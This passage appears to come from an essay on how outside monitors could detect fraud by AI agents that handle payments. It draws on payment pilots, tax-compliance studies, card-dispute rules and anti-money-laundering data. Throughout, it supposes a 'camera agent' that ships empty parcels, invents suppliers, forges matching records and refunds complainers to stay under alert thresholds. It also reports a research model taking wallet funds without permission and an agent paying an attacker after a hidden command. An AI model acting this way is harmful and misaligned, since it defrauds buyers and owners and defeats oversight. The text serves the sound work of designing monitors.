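Verification also benefits honest agents, because fraud detectors easily misclassify their purchases as fraud. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, quotes Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, on a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server with no sign of a human at the keyboard. Such a purchase looks suspicious but is routine for an agent running an errand. American Express makes a similar case to merchants, and its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that giving payment credentials only to verified agents should reduce customer disputes.

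The two pilots that Daly covered in November 2026 test different parts of the idea.

| | Visa, BILL and Billtrust | J.P. Morgan and Hyundai Card |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pay suppliers' invoices | Exchange currency to keep a euro account topped up |
| What identifies the agent | Its registration in Visa's directory | A check of its identity and signed mandate |
| What limits it | The buyer's approved payment instruction | Preset limits; a human reviews other requests, or the system rejects them |
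| Money involved | Real invoice payments | Simulated trades only |

In the first pilot, Visa ties each payment to a specific invoice. The supplier's payment site recognises the registered agent and lets it skip the puzzles that normally block bots. An auditor could then compare the invoice, the buyer's approval and the payment without asking the agent for any of them, though the invoice could still be for goods that don't exist.

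The second pilot was a less demanding test. Singh reports in *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* that J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, built both the agents and the controls that checked them, while Hyundai Card designed the scenarios and authorisation rules. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told CNBC that an agent "will never be able to do anything out of the box", according to CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*. That may be true of payments inside the system, but J.P. Morgan's limits would not affect an account or wallet the agent had opened elsewhere.

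Registration would also be more useful if it carried over from one payment company to another. Otherwise, an agent that Visa had removed might register with Mastercard. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Ant International is working with both card networks on a shared framework.

Adoption of agent payment protocols was uneven in early 2026, when Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed their security in *SoK*. They found that x402 was in early use but not yet standardised. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, was the most mature protocol they examined. The Agent Payments Protocol, which uses machine-readable statements of what a payment should achieve, had no widely adopted implementation. They also cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in payments between agents on one platform,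 made without escrow or verification.

### Does cryptocurrency make agents more dangerous?

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that this access can make harm by an agent harder to stop or reverse. A bank can freeze an agent's account and can often reverse a mistaken payment. On a blockchain, there may be no one who can do either. An agent can also deploy a smart contract, a program that holds and sends money automatically and that in most cases nobody can change afterwards. Marino and Juels imagine an owner telling an agent to increase its holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which could keep taking victims' money after someone discovers the fraud.

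In their two real examples, the agents weren't hiding anything, but both cases show how much money an agent can lose in one irreversible payment. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another sent $100,000 to an attacker who had covertly given it a command. According to CryptoPotato, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a research model had taken funds from a developer's wallet without permission. This happened on a test network, where coins have no real value.

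Irreversible payments also change how much the camera agent could lose from its week of empty parcels. If buyers paid by card, exposure could cost it $6,000 in refunds, which would make the fraud unprofitable if exposure was likely enough. If they paid in cryptocurrency and nobody could recover the money, exposure might cost it nothing, in which case even certain exposure would not deter it. A deposit would then matter more, because the marketplace could take it without the agent's cooperation.

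Marino and Juels accept that exchanges and stablecoin issuers can exert some control, but point out that users can choose exchanges and issuers with lax checks. They recommend testing agents' blockchain skills before release, adapting fraud detectors to look for agents on blockchains, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents deploy.

See and Tan (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, are more optimistic, because a programmable payment can include its own checks. In their demonstration, a buyer's agent signs a payment, and a second agent submits it to a program that checks it against sanctions rules and a limit on money of unknown origin. The program returns pass, fail or pending, and records the result on the blockchain. In one scenario, the payment exceeds the limit and the buyer has not yet shown where the money came from. The second agent splits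 the payment in two, releases the part within the limit and holds the rest in escrow until the buyer supplies the evidence.

A bank transfer rarely comes with such a clear public record of which checks it passed. But if the buyer's agent writes its own statement about where the money came from, the blockchain will preserve that statement even if it is false. The demonstration also involved agents that used the system as intended, so it doesn't show what would happen if a dishonest agent looked for a payment system without these checks.

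The two papers are therefore compatible. An agent with an unrestricted wallet can do harm that is hard to undo, while an agent that must pay through a system with signed mandates may leave better evidence than a person with a company card. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls the goal "bounded autonomy", meaning that owners delegate as much as they can safely control. For the camera business, the owner could give the agent a mandate and no other means of payment, but would then need to check that it had not acquired any.

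### When the choice of rail is a signal

Dishonest agents are unlikely to choose the payment systems that best identify their users. But if most businesses of a certain kind use systems that identify users well, a business that avoids them stands out, and that can be a signal even if the monitor never traces a payment.

A payment method is weaker evidence of dishonesty when more honest businesses use it. In the earlier example, a marketplace has 100,000 sellers, 100 of them dishonest. If 1 percent of the honest sellers and 30 percent of the dishonest ones ask buyers to pay in cryptocurrency, that makes 999 honest sellers and 30 dishonest ones. A seller who asks for cryptocurrency is then about 29 times as likely to be dishonest as the average seller, but about 97 percent of those who ask are honest.

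A change in the payment method a seller accepts can be stronger evidence of dishonesty than the method itself. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 honest sellers and 100 dishonest ones, and in a given month 0.05 percent of the honest sellers and 20 percent of the dishonest ones switch to cryptocurrency after a long period of taking only cards. That is 50 honest sellers and 20 dishonest ones, so nearly three in ten of those who switched would be dishonest. These figures are invented, and a marketplace would need its own data, but honest businesses probably have fewer reasons to abandon a working payment system than to have started with an unusual one.

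There are good reasons to use a poorly identified rail, and a monitor can check some of them.

| Lawful reason | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|
| The owner has no bank account | Whether the business has used prepaid cards since it started |
| A foreign supplier cannot easily receive bank transfers | Whether the supplier's goods arrive |
| The agent buys many tiny online services | Whether the providers' bills match the payments |
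| The owner wants privacy, for example from an abusive partner | Very little, without defeating the purpose |

The US deposit insurer, the FDIC, found that 4.2 percent of American households, about 5.6 million, had no bank account in 2023. A marketplace that banned prepaid cards would exclude some of these people to catch a few fraudsters, who could move to mule accounts anyway. The last row is a reason not to demand an explanation from everyone. A monitor could ask only about large sums, or about payments with no obvious connection to the business.

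The third reason will become more common as agents spread. If thousands of honest agents pay for data through x402, a stablecoin payment to a data provider will be almost useless as a warning sign, but one for $4,400 of used cameras would still be odd if the wholesaler normally took bank transfers. The monitor therefore has to compare each payment with what similar businesses use for the same kind of purchase, and update the comparison as habits change.

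A careful agent might learn that unusual payment methods attract attention, and so keep using a bank. The monitor would then lose this signal, but the payments would go through a bank that had identified an account holder and could hold the money. To avoid both the attention and the bank's controls, the agent would need a well-identified account in someone else's name. Because an agent might find one, an ordinary bank transfer should not count as evidence that a business is honest.

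## Reports from customers and trading partners

Third-party reporting is information about an actor that an authority or monitor gets from those who deal with the actor. It is most useful when they lose money if the actor cheats, because that gives them a reason to contradict its account. For example, a seller who takes payment for cameras and never sends them can use a borrowed bank account to hide who receives the money, but every buyer still knows that no camera came. Tax authorities have relied on third-party reports for decades, and economists have measured how much cheating they prevent.

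### Income that someone else has reported

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. They randomly chose half for a thorough audit and left the rest unaudited. Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer, had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The following year, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

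If an employee leaves a salary off their tax return, the return won't match the employer's report, and the tax authority can find the mismatch without an audit. The results suggest that many Danes declare their wages honestly because they could not get away with underreporting them.

Although the audits were random, people were not randomly assigned their type of income. Those who report their own income often run a business, and they may differ from employees in other ways, including how willing they are to cheat. A better test would compare income with and without a third-party record within the same business.

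### Buyers who want a receipt

Chile's value-added tax (VAT) makes such a comparison possible. A firm there pays 19 percent on the difference between its sales and its purchases. Suppose a wholesaler sells a camera to a shop for $110 plus $20.90 in tax. If the wholesaler leaves the sale out of its books, it saves $20.90. But the shop needs a receipt to deduct that $20.90 from its own tax bill, so it will insist on one. Together, the two firms gain nothing by hiding the sale unless the shop also hides its sale to a consumer, who has no use for a receipt.

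*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether these receipts deter cheating in an experiment with 445,734 Chilean firms. The tax authority warned about 102,000 randomly chosen firms by letter that it might audit them if it found irregularities. The median warned firm's declared VAT soon rose about 12 percent above that of firms that received no letter, and the effect took about 15 months to fade. Letters about new features on the authority's website had no such effect, so the firms were reacting to the threat of an audit.

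The table covers 133,156 firms that sold both to other firms and to consumers.

| What the firm declared | Change in the chance of declaring more than a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Sales to consumers | Up 1.33 percentage points |
| Sales to other firms | Up 0.12 points, which could be chance |
| Purchases from other firms | Up 0.16 points, which could be chance |

A firm that fears an audit will declare whatever it has been hiding. These firms declared more sales to consumers but barely changed what they declared in sales to other firms, so they had probably hidden few of those. Sales to consumers may differ in other ways too, but differences in honesty between firms can't explain the result, because both kinds of sales come from the same firms.

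The receipts deterred cheating even though the authority rarely saw them. Most Chilean firms kept their records in handwritten books, which officials could check only during an audit. An owner might likewise deter the camera agent without reading every courier record, if the agent knew the owner could read them.

That depends on the agent expecting someone to look. In Pomeranz's second experiment, the authority warned half of 5,600 very small firms it suspected of evasion that an audit was coming. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while the warned firms' own customers did not change detectably. The warned firms had probably started to insist on receipts, which forced their suppliers to declare the sales. The same tax rules had evidently affected them much less before the warning. Because of delays and an earthquake,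 the authority audited only about 27 percent of the 5,600 firms, so the results cover only the audited firms' trading partners.

### Moving the lie to another line

Someone who can no longer lie about one number may lie about another. A campaign in Ecuador shows how completely this displacement can undo a check. In 2011 and 2012, the country's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct their returns because they had declared less revenue than third-party records showed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the original returns with the corrected ones.

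| | 2011 notices, which gave no figure | 2012 notices, which gave the authority's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that filed a correction | 19% | 11% and 16% in two rounds |
| Corrected returns that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 36% |
| Revenue added for each dollar of the gap | 36 cents | 93 cents |
| Costs added for each dollar of new revenue | 94 cents | About a dollar |

The last two rows cover only firms that raised their revenue. Over both years, these firms added 96 cents of costs for each extra dollar of revenue. A firm that learned of a $100,000 gap would therefore declare about $93,000 more revenue and $89,000 more costs, and pay tax on less than $4,000 of extra profit. Firms most often raised "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to check.

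Some of the added costs may have been genuine, because a firm that wants to look small has a reason to leave out real costs as well as real sales. The authority could not tell which costs were false without a full audit. But honest forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the misreporting overall, since 28 percent of the firms that received notices had originally declared no revenue.

These results suggest that an owner should question the agent before revealing what the outside records show. Suppose the courier collected 12 fewer parcels than the camera agent's log shows. If the owner mentions the 12, the agent can falsely mark 12 orders as cancelled to explain the gap. The owner would learn more by first asking the agent to account for every order. An honest agent with good records should find all 12, while a dishonest one has to guess how many the owner knows about. The Ecuadorian firms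 that had to guess admitted to little more than a third of the gap.

If the owner checks only payments to camera suppliers, the agent could divert money by paying for imaginary repairs or advertising instead. A check on how many cameras reach their buyers would be harder to evade, because the fraud consists of not sending the cameras.

### Paying for a false invoice

In the Chilean example, the wholesaler prefers to declare a small sale because it has to pay tax on the sale. A firm that never intends to pay tax has no such preference, and can sell false invoices to anyone who wants to claim extra costs. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023), in *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, studied 811 of these "ghost firms" in Ecuador. About 5 percent of potential clients used their invoices in 2015. On average, the invoices made up 14.1 percent of those clients' purchases by value. From 2010 to 2015,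 clients claimed $2.1 billion of purchases from ghost firms.

The false invoices differed from the same clients' ordinary ones.

| Pattern | Invoices from ghost firms | Other invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Amount before tax is a multiple of $500 | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Number in December, compared with a typical month from January to June | More than double | About 6% higher |
| Amounts just under $5,000 including tax | Strong bunching | Little or none |

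Clients probably bought more invoices in December because by then they knew how much profit they wanted to hide. The invoices bunch below $5,000 because Ecuador requires firms to make larger payments by bank transfer, cheque or card. Above that amount, a ghost firm would need a traceable bank account, and the client would have to send it real money and trust it to send the money back.

Round numbers are a weaker clue than they may appear from the table. If 4 in every 100 invoices were false, only about 28 percent of the invoices for multiples of $500 would be false. An agent could also easily choose less round amounts for its invented supplier. A monitor would do better to ask for a record of the payment for each invoice and evidence that the goods arrived.

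Ghost firms are difficult to punish because they can close and reappear under another name, and the registered owner may be dead or a victim of identity theft. In 2016 the tax authority therefore started writing to their clients, which had real businesses to lose. It sent 1,589 companies 2,382 notices, each challenging a specific amount of false costs. About a quarter of the notices led to a corrected return with lower costs, and the companies that responded declared $20.6 million more tax within three months.

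Displacement was much weaker this time. For each dollar that the authority challenged, the companies that responded cut their declared non-labour costs by 98 cents but raised other declared costs, such as wages, so their total declared costs fell by 72 cents. They did not systematically reduce their declared revenue to compensate, perhaps because customers' records already covered much of it.

The invented supplier in the camera business could also disappear suddenly, so the owner should make the business justify each payment rather than try to trace the recipient. Real suppliers also need a way to show that they are genuine. In Ecuador, about 7 percent of the suspected ghost firms were removed from the list before the authority finalised it.

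### How card disputes reach a monitor

Unlike a ghost firm, the camera buyers have interests opposed to the agent's. Each has lost $150 and can try to recover it by disputing the card payment with the bank that issued the card. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) lists "Goods or Services Not Provided" as a ground for a dispute. If the bank accepts the claim, it reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The money comes back through the acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles the seller's card payments. The agent can contest the claim, but it would need evidence of delivery.

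Card networks also count disputes to find bad sellers. Each month, Visa (2025) counts a seller's disputes and fraud reports from online and other remote sales, then divides the total by the number of those sales that settled. It acts if both the count and the ratio are too high. On 1 April 2026, it cut the permitted ratio by nearly a third in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region. According to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*, a guide from the payment company Checkout.com, a seller that exceeds the limit more than once in 12 months faces a fee of $8 for each further dispute or fraud report.

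This rule alone would not catch the camera agent, because the business sells too few cameras to reach the minimum count even if every buyer disputed the payment. But Visa also applies a limit to all of an acquirer's sellers together. PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) lists acquirer fines of $4 or $8 per case, depending on how high the ratio is. An acquirer therefore has a reason to investigate a small shop with 40 disputes a week. Spreading the sales over ten accounts with the same acquirer would not lower the acquirer's total.

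Mastercard's main programme, like Visa's, combines a count with a ratio, but it can apply to a mid-sized online shop that Visa's merchant test ignores, according to Redo's *The Mastercard excessive chargeback program flags you at 100 chargebacks*. A separate programme for suspected scams took full effect on 24 July 2026. The acquirer has 72 hours to investigate a flagged seller and must close the seller's account immediately if it confirms a scam, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargebacks Knowledge Guide*. The seller also goes on a list of terminated merchants. Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship* says that reports from card issuers and other scam signals can trigger an investigation even if the seller's dispute ratio is acceptable. All three companies sell services to merchants who worry about disputes or returns, so they have some interest in making the rules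 sound alarming.

The scam programme suits the camera fraud better, because a few detailed reports of missing cameras can matter before the monthly totals do. It is also harsher on mistakes, because a seller whose courier has lost a van full of parcels could look much like a scammer for a few days and would have only 72 hours to prove otherwise.

### Complaints, reviews and refunds

Outsiders' reports differ in how easily the agent could produce or prevent them.

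| Report | Could the agent create it? | Could the agent prevent or hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good review | Yes, through accounts it controls or people it pays | It has no reason to |
| A bad review | Yes, against a competitor | Only by satisfying or paying the buyer |
| An email complaint to the shop | Yes | Yes, because it runs the mailbox |
| A complaint to the marketplace | Yes, through a buyer's account | Only by satisfying or paying the buyer first |
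| A card dispute | Yes, but it needs a card and a purchase | Only by satisfying or paying the buyer first |

A card dispute is more informative than a bad review because the person making it has paid and has told a bank that something went wrong. Cheated buyers have a reason to complain, but a dishonest buyer who received a camera also gains by claiming that it never came. A monitor should therefore compare the complaint with the courier's records.

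Good reviews are much weaker evidence of an agent's honesty than complaints from cheated buyers are of its dishonesty, because the agent can easily write or buy good reviews. A marketplace could give more weight to reviews from buyers with a long purchase history, but complaints would still be better evidence.

An agent can pay to prevent some of those complaints. Visa generally leaves disputes out of a seller's ratio if the seller resolves them before they become formal, so an agent could keep its ratio low by quickly refunding anyone who complains. The camera business earns $1,200 in a week of honest trading. If the agent shipped nothing and refunded every complaint, it would keep $150 from each buyer who didn't complain, so it would need more than eight such buyers out of 40 to earn more.

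Many buyers might not bother to report a missing $5 lens cap, though few would forget a missing $150 camera. The fraud breaks even with honest selling when the share of buyers who stay silent equals the honest profit margin, here $30 out of $150, or 20 percent. A business with a 5 percent margin would need only one silent buyer in 20. Refunds are therefore a useful signal, and a marketplace that counts only unresolved disputes would miss this fraud.

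### When nobody complains in time

Buyers take time to realise that something is wrong, because they first wait for the parcel, write to the shop and perhaps accept an excuse. If they wait three weeks before disputing the payment, the camera agent will have collected $18,000 by the time the first dispute arrives.

This delay also makes a growing seller's dispute rate look too low. Suppose a shop's sales double every month, and it cheats 4 percent of its buyers, each of whom files a dispute a month after the sale. Dividing this month's disputes by this month's sales gives only 2 percent. ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained* describes a test that uses the previous month's sales instead, which here would give the correct 4 percent. A marketplace can be more precise by matching each dispute to its original order.

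Some victims never notice the fraud. A buyer may not realize that a camera has a cheaper lens than the listing promised, and couldn't report it unless someone else told them.

Other people know about the fraud but don't report it because they share the proceeds. The ghost firms' clients had good reason to keep quiet, as did the Singapore accountant who signed false letters for Wirecard. If the agent gave buyers a discount for paying without a receipt, both the agent and the buyers could benefit at the tax authority's expense. Those buyers would be unlikely to complain, so a monitor that relied on complaints would rate the shop as unusually good.

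An agent's victim may be someone other than a customer or trading partner. An agent could resell stolen cameras at low prices, ship them promptly and earn excellent reviews. It could also cheat the owner by overpaying a supplier that it controlled, and the 40 weekly buyers would still receive their cameras and have nothing to report.

### From taxpayers to AI agents

None of the tax studies involved AI agents. Their findings should apply best to AI agents where an outsider's behavior doesn't depend on who is cheating. A Danish employer reports a salary to the tax authority regardless of the employee's honesty, and a buyer who receives nothing can dispute the payment whether a person or an AI ran the shop.

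But employers have a legal duty to report wages, while a camera buyer may decide that complaining isn't worth the trouble. The camera agent also chooses its suppliers and could invent one, whereas a Danish employee would struggle to invent an employer with its own records. Reports from an agent's trading partners would therefore probably work less well than the very low evasion on third-party-reported income in Denmark suggests.

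The Ecuadorian evidence may be too optimistic as well. A client that sent real money to a ghost firm had to trust the firm to return it, which isn't necessary for an agent that controls both businesses. The agent could also change the rest of its accounts within minutes of learning about a new check, and keep them consistent with one another.

It is less clear how an agent would respond to the threat of an audit. Chilean firms declared more because their owners had something to lose, but most of the Ecuadorian firms ignored their notices. An agent might not care about a fine, or it might become honest as soon as it learned that someone was checking.

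Researchers could test this by running a version of these experiments in a simulated shop. They could tell a random half of the agents that the owner will compare their supplier payments with the bank's records, then see whether false entries disappear or move to advertising and repairs. The simulation would record every purchase, so researchers could tell which of the added costs were real, which the Ecuadorian authority could not do.

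## Checking several signals against one another

A dishonest buyer can dispute a card charge, a broken scanner can cause a missing courier scan, and a shop selling old stock can go a week without paying suppliers. A monitor that acted on any one of these signals would accuse many honest businesses. The fourth premise of the argument for external monitoring is that a monitor can read the signals with tolerable error. That depends largely on how accurate imperfect signals are when combined.

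### Four records of one sale

In an honest camera sale, the shop buys a camera, a customer pays for it, a courier carries it, and a real person receives it. In a week with 40 honest sales, the business should receive $6,000, pay suppliers $4,400, and have 40 collection scans and about 40 different buyers. If the agent logs 40 completed sales but one of these records is missing, the missing record is a clue to what happened.

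| What is missing | Possible fraud | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | The agent invented the sales, or told buyers to pay another account | The marketplace is still holding the money |
| Shipments | The agent kept the cameras or sold them elsewhere | Buyers collected their cameras in person |
| Stock purchases | The parcels are empty, or the cameras are stolen | The shop is selling old stock |
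| Real buyers | The agent is buying from itself to improve its ratings | A dealer is buying in bulk |

Each record an agent fakes creates a need to fake another, often one that someone else keeps. If the camera agent stops trading honestly and neither buys nor ships cameras, both the purchase and shipping records will be missing. It could post 40 empty boxes to create shipping records, but the bank's list would still show no camera purchases. It could then pay an invented supplier, but a real supplier would have delivered 40 cameras to the shop, so the owner could ask for the delivery records. The 40 buyers would also still be angry that they received no cameras.

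Some innocent explanations also hold only for a limited time. A shop with 80 cameras in stock can sell 40 a week for two weeks without buying any. If it ships another 40 parcels in the third week without buying more, the 120 parcels can't all contain cameras from that stock.

Even a false log is useful here, because the owner can check its specific claims against other records. If the agent logs that order 1,204 went out on Tuesday, the owner can look for that order on the courier's list. The owner could require an order number, a tracking number and a supplier's invoice for every sale, so that a dishonest agent couldn't keep its entries too vague to check.

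### Why most single alerts are wrong

Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents are fraudulent, and a signal flags 80 percent of the fraudulent ones and 2 percent of the honest ones. Only about 4 percent of the flagged agents would be fraudulent.

The monitor could wait for a second signal of the same quality before acting. The table shows how much this helps, depending on how often the two signals make the same mistakes.

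| Second signal | Fraudulent agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Independent of the first | 64 | 40 | 62% |
| Also flags 30% of the honest agents that the first one flags | 64 | 599 | 10% |
| Repeats the first | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |

Before any alert, the odds that an agent is fraudulent are 1 to 999. The first signal is 40 times as likely to flag a fraudulent agent as an honest one, so an alert raises the odds to 40 to 999. An independent second alert multiplies the odds by 40 again, to 1,600 to 999, a probability of about 62 percent. If the second alert only repeats the first, the odds stay at 40 to 999.

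Two signals are independent if, among honest agents, an alert from one doesn't make an alert from the other more likely, and the same is true among fraudulent agents. Signals can fail this test even when the agent controls neither. For example, if a courier loses a van full of parcels, delivery scans go missing and buyers complain, so those two signals often raise false alarms together. Missing scans and missing supplier payments are a better pair, because a courier's problems don't stop a shop from paying its suppliers. A monitor should therefore combine signals that have different innocent explanations.

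An agent can also forge several records that support one another. For example, it could invent a supplier and write a matching invoice, payment reference and email. A monitor should count these as one piece of evidence because the agent wrote all three.

In the example, a monitor that waits for two alerts misses 36 fraudulent agents instead of 20. A third independent signal would make more than 98 percent of alerts correct, but the monitor would then miss almost half of the fraudulent agents. It could miss fewer by weighing the evidence instead of requiring every signal to agree, so that 40 complaints in a week would be enough on their own to raise an alert.

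### What banks could find together

*Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, tested the value of combining records on simulated bank payments. The simulation covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses that used 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers planted money-laundering networks in the data. Some passed money through several layers of accounts, and others split cash deposits to stay below reporting thresholds.

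Simple rules applied to each institution's own data found at most 25 percent of the launderers. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many in the same data. The best detector overall was a graph neural network, which treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, and classifies each account partly by its connections. It found about 80 percent of the launderers when given data on payments across all six countries.

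Most of the models trained on labelled examples also flagged fewer honest accounts than the rules did. They flagged about 40 percent fewer when each institution worked alone and about 75 percent fewer when the models used payment data from a whole country.

Perhaps half of the rise from 25 to 80 percent therefore came from better models, which a bank could adopt without seeing anyone else's data, and the rest came from seeing data beyond a single bank's own.

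*Project Hertha*, a later experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, found a smaller benefit from sharing, probably in part because its simulated banks already used a good model. It simulated a year of 308 million payments among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, and planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The banks knew a lot about their own customers but couldn't see the whole network. The payment system's operator could see payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount and purpose, with code numbers in place of names.

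| Who looked for illicit accounts | Share found, all schemes | Types of scheme in the training data | New types of scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system alone | 39% | 48% | 31% |
| Banks alone | 44% | 52% | 33% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 49% | 57% | 41% |

Each detector flagged the riskiest 1 percent of accounts. About 1 percent of accounts were illicit, so even in the best case roughly half of the flagged accounts were honest. If 1 account in 1,000 had been illicit, and the detector's catch rate and false alarm rate had stayed the same, only about 9 percent of the flagged accounts would have been illicit.

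The payment system could make its alerts more accurate by raising fewer of them. Only 5 percent of the 500 accounts it rated riskiest were honest, but when it flagged enough accounts to find 51 percent of the illicit ones, 73 percent of the flagged accounts were honest.

Sharing helped most with schemes that ran through many accounts at many banks. The payment system was much less effective against schemes that used few accounts and several payment methods. An agent with ten borrowed accounts might resemble the first kind, but a camera shop with one account is closer to the second. Hertha also didn't simulate business accounts, so it is weak evidence about shops.

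In both projects, the researchers knew which accounts were illicit because they had planted the schemes. Real banks know only about the launderers that someone has caught. A model trained on their records will flag people similar to those launderers and treat undiscovered ones as honest customers. Having no past cases to learn from is worse still. In Hertha, the payment system's models found only 6 percent of illicit accounts without past cases, compared with 39 percent with them. Monitors of AI agents would have the same difficulty, because they have very few confirmed frauds by agents to learn from.

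Neither project compared payments with parcels or stock. Aurora's report says detecting laundering through trade can require invoices and shipping records, which the project's data did not include. It also calls for long trials with real data, run alongside existing monitoring.

### How real monitoring performs

Financial monitoring produces millions of reports a year. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports, the automatic reports on cash transactions above $10,000.

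GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to look at only about 5.4 percent of the currency reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. That higher threshold would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports in every year since 2014.

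Suspicious activity reports rest on a bank's judgement, yet a study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that only about 4 percent of more than 640,000 reports filed in 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may be too low, because the banks want lighter rules and may not always know when an investigator has used a report.

According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), only 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a report from a bank or another business. But in 88.6 percent of all those opened, at least one such report already existed on the main suspect. The reports seem to be much more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding a new one.

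Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that investigators should therefore get a warrant for the records once they have a suspect. His figure of 275 covers only one agency and relies on an estimate of how many investigations it opened, but the distinction between starting a case and helping with one still matters for monitoring agents. The owner of the camera business might learn of the fraud from one angry buyer, then use the bank's and courier's records to find out how many other buyers were defrauded.

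### How much dirty money does anyone stop?

Authorities intercept little criminal money, by these estimates. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) reports that EU countries froze or seized 2.2 percent of estimated criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014, and ultimately confiscated 1.1 percent. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that anti-money-laundering policy has less than a 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the money recovered. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) gives the underlying amounts as about $3 billion recovered out of $3 trillion, at a cost of $300 billion.

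All these percentages depend on how much criminal money exists, which nobody knows. If the true total were half as large as assumed, the share intercepted would be twice as high. A common estimate is that people launder 2 to 5 percent of the world's economic output each year. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026), published in F&D, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), still uses this figure. But Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes* describes an expert who spent two days at the IMF's headquarters looking for someone to explain it and concluded that it had no real basis. Levi, Reuter and Haliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, found no credible estimate of the total, either worldwide or for individual countries.

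The Joffe Trust's *Measuring the Scale of UK Money Laundering* (2026) proposes tracking measurable indicators such as the commission launderers charge, because a rising commission would suggest that laundering had become harder. Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, though it found that the control system helps enforce laws against criminal enterprises. Reuter called the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", according to Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*.

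Besides weak signals, Nazzari and Reuter blame poor regulatory oversight and major banks that repeatedly failed to meet their obligations. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over money laundering and faced more than $3 billion in penalties (The Regulatory Review, *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?*, 2026).

Fraud may be easier to stop when a victim complains quickly. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to freeze money stolen through online fraud. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it, and its partners froze half. The programme handled only 392 referrals that year, so these cases may not be typical. Still, the camera fraud is more like them than like drug money, which nobody reports missing.

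### Objections to combining records

A combined record reveals much more about people than any single record does. Users searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025, and Anthony argues that these searches should have required warrants. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general also found that FinCEN had not met several data protection requirements.

Technical safeguards can help. Aurora's researchers tried to encrypt all the data in a form that a computer could still analyse, but the encrypted files were too large, so they encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data. With these protections, the best model still found about 75 percent of the launderers across borders. But encrypted data is not anonymous, because anyone with the key can identify people again. For a single shop, it may be enough to ask the courier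 how many parcels it collected, which reveals nothing about the buyers.

Combining records would not prevent wrongful account closures either. In the earlier example, a monitor that closed every account with two independent alerts would close 40 honest businesses along with 64 fraudulent ones. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that banks' fear of penalties already leads them to report too much and to drop customers who seem risky. A marketplace could respond in stages. One alert would prompt an automatic check of the courier's records, and a second would delay payouts while someone asked the owner for an explanation. A person would have to consider the owner's answer before the account could be closed. A delayed payout can still hurt a small shop that needs the money to buy stock.

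Honest businesses also have to spend time and money on these checks. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute (2024), 15 large banks estimated that each suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours of work. Matching 40 orders with 40 parcels should take far less work because a program can do most of it. Someone would still have to look into the mismatches, and even honest shops would have plenty of them because of refunds, split deliveries and late invoices.

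Some records, such as card disputes, also arrive too late to prevent losses. But within the first week, the owner can compare the bank's payments with the courier's collections. A monitor could act provisionally on these early records, then use the disputes to confirm or drop the suspicion.

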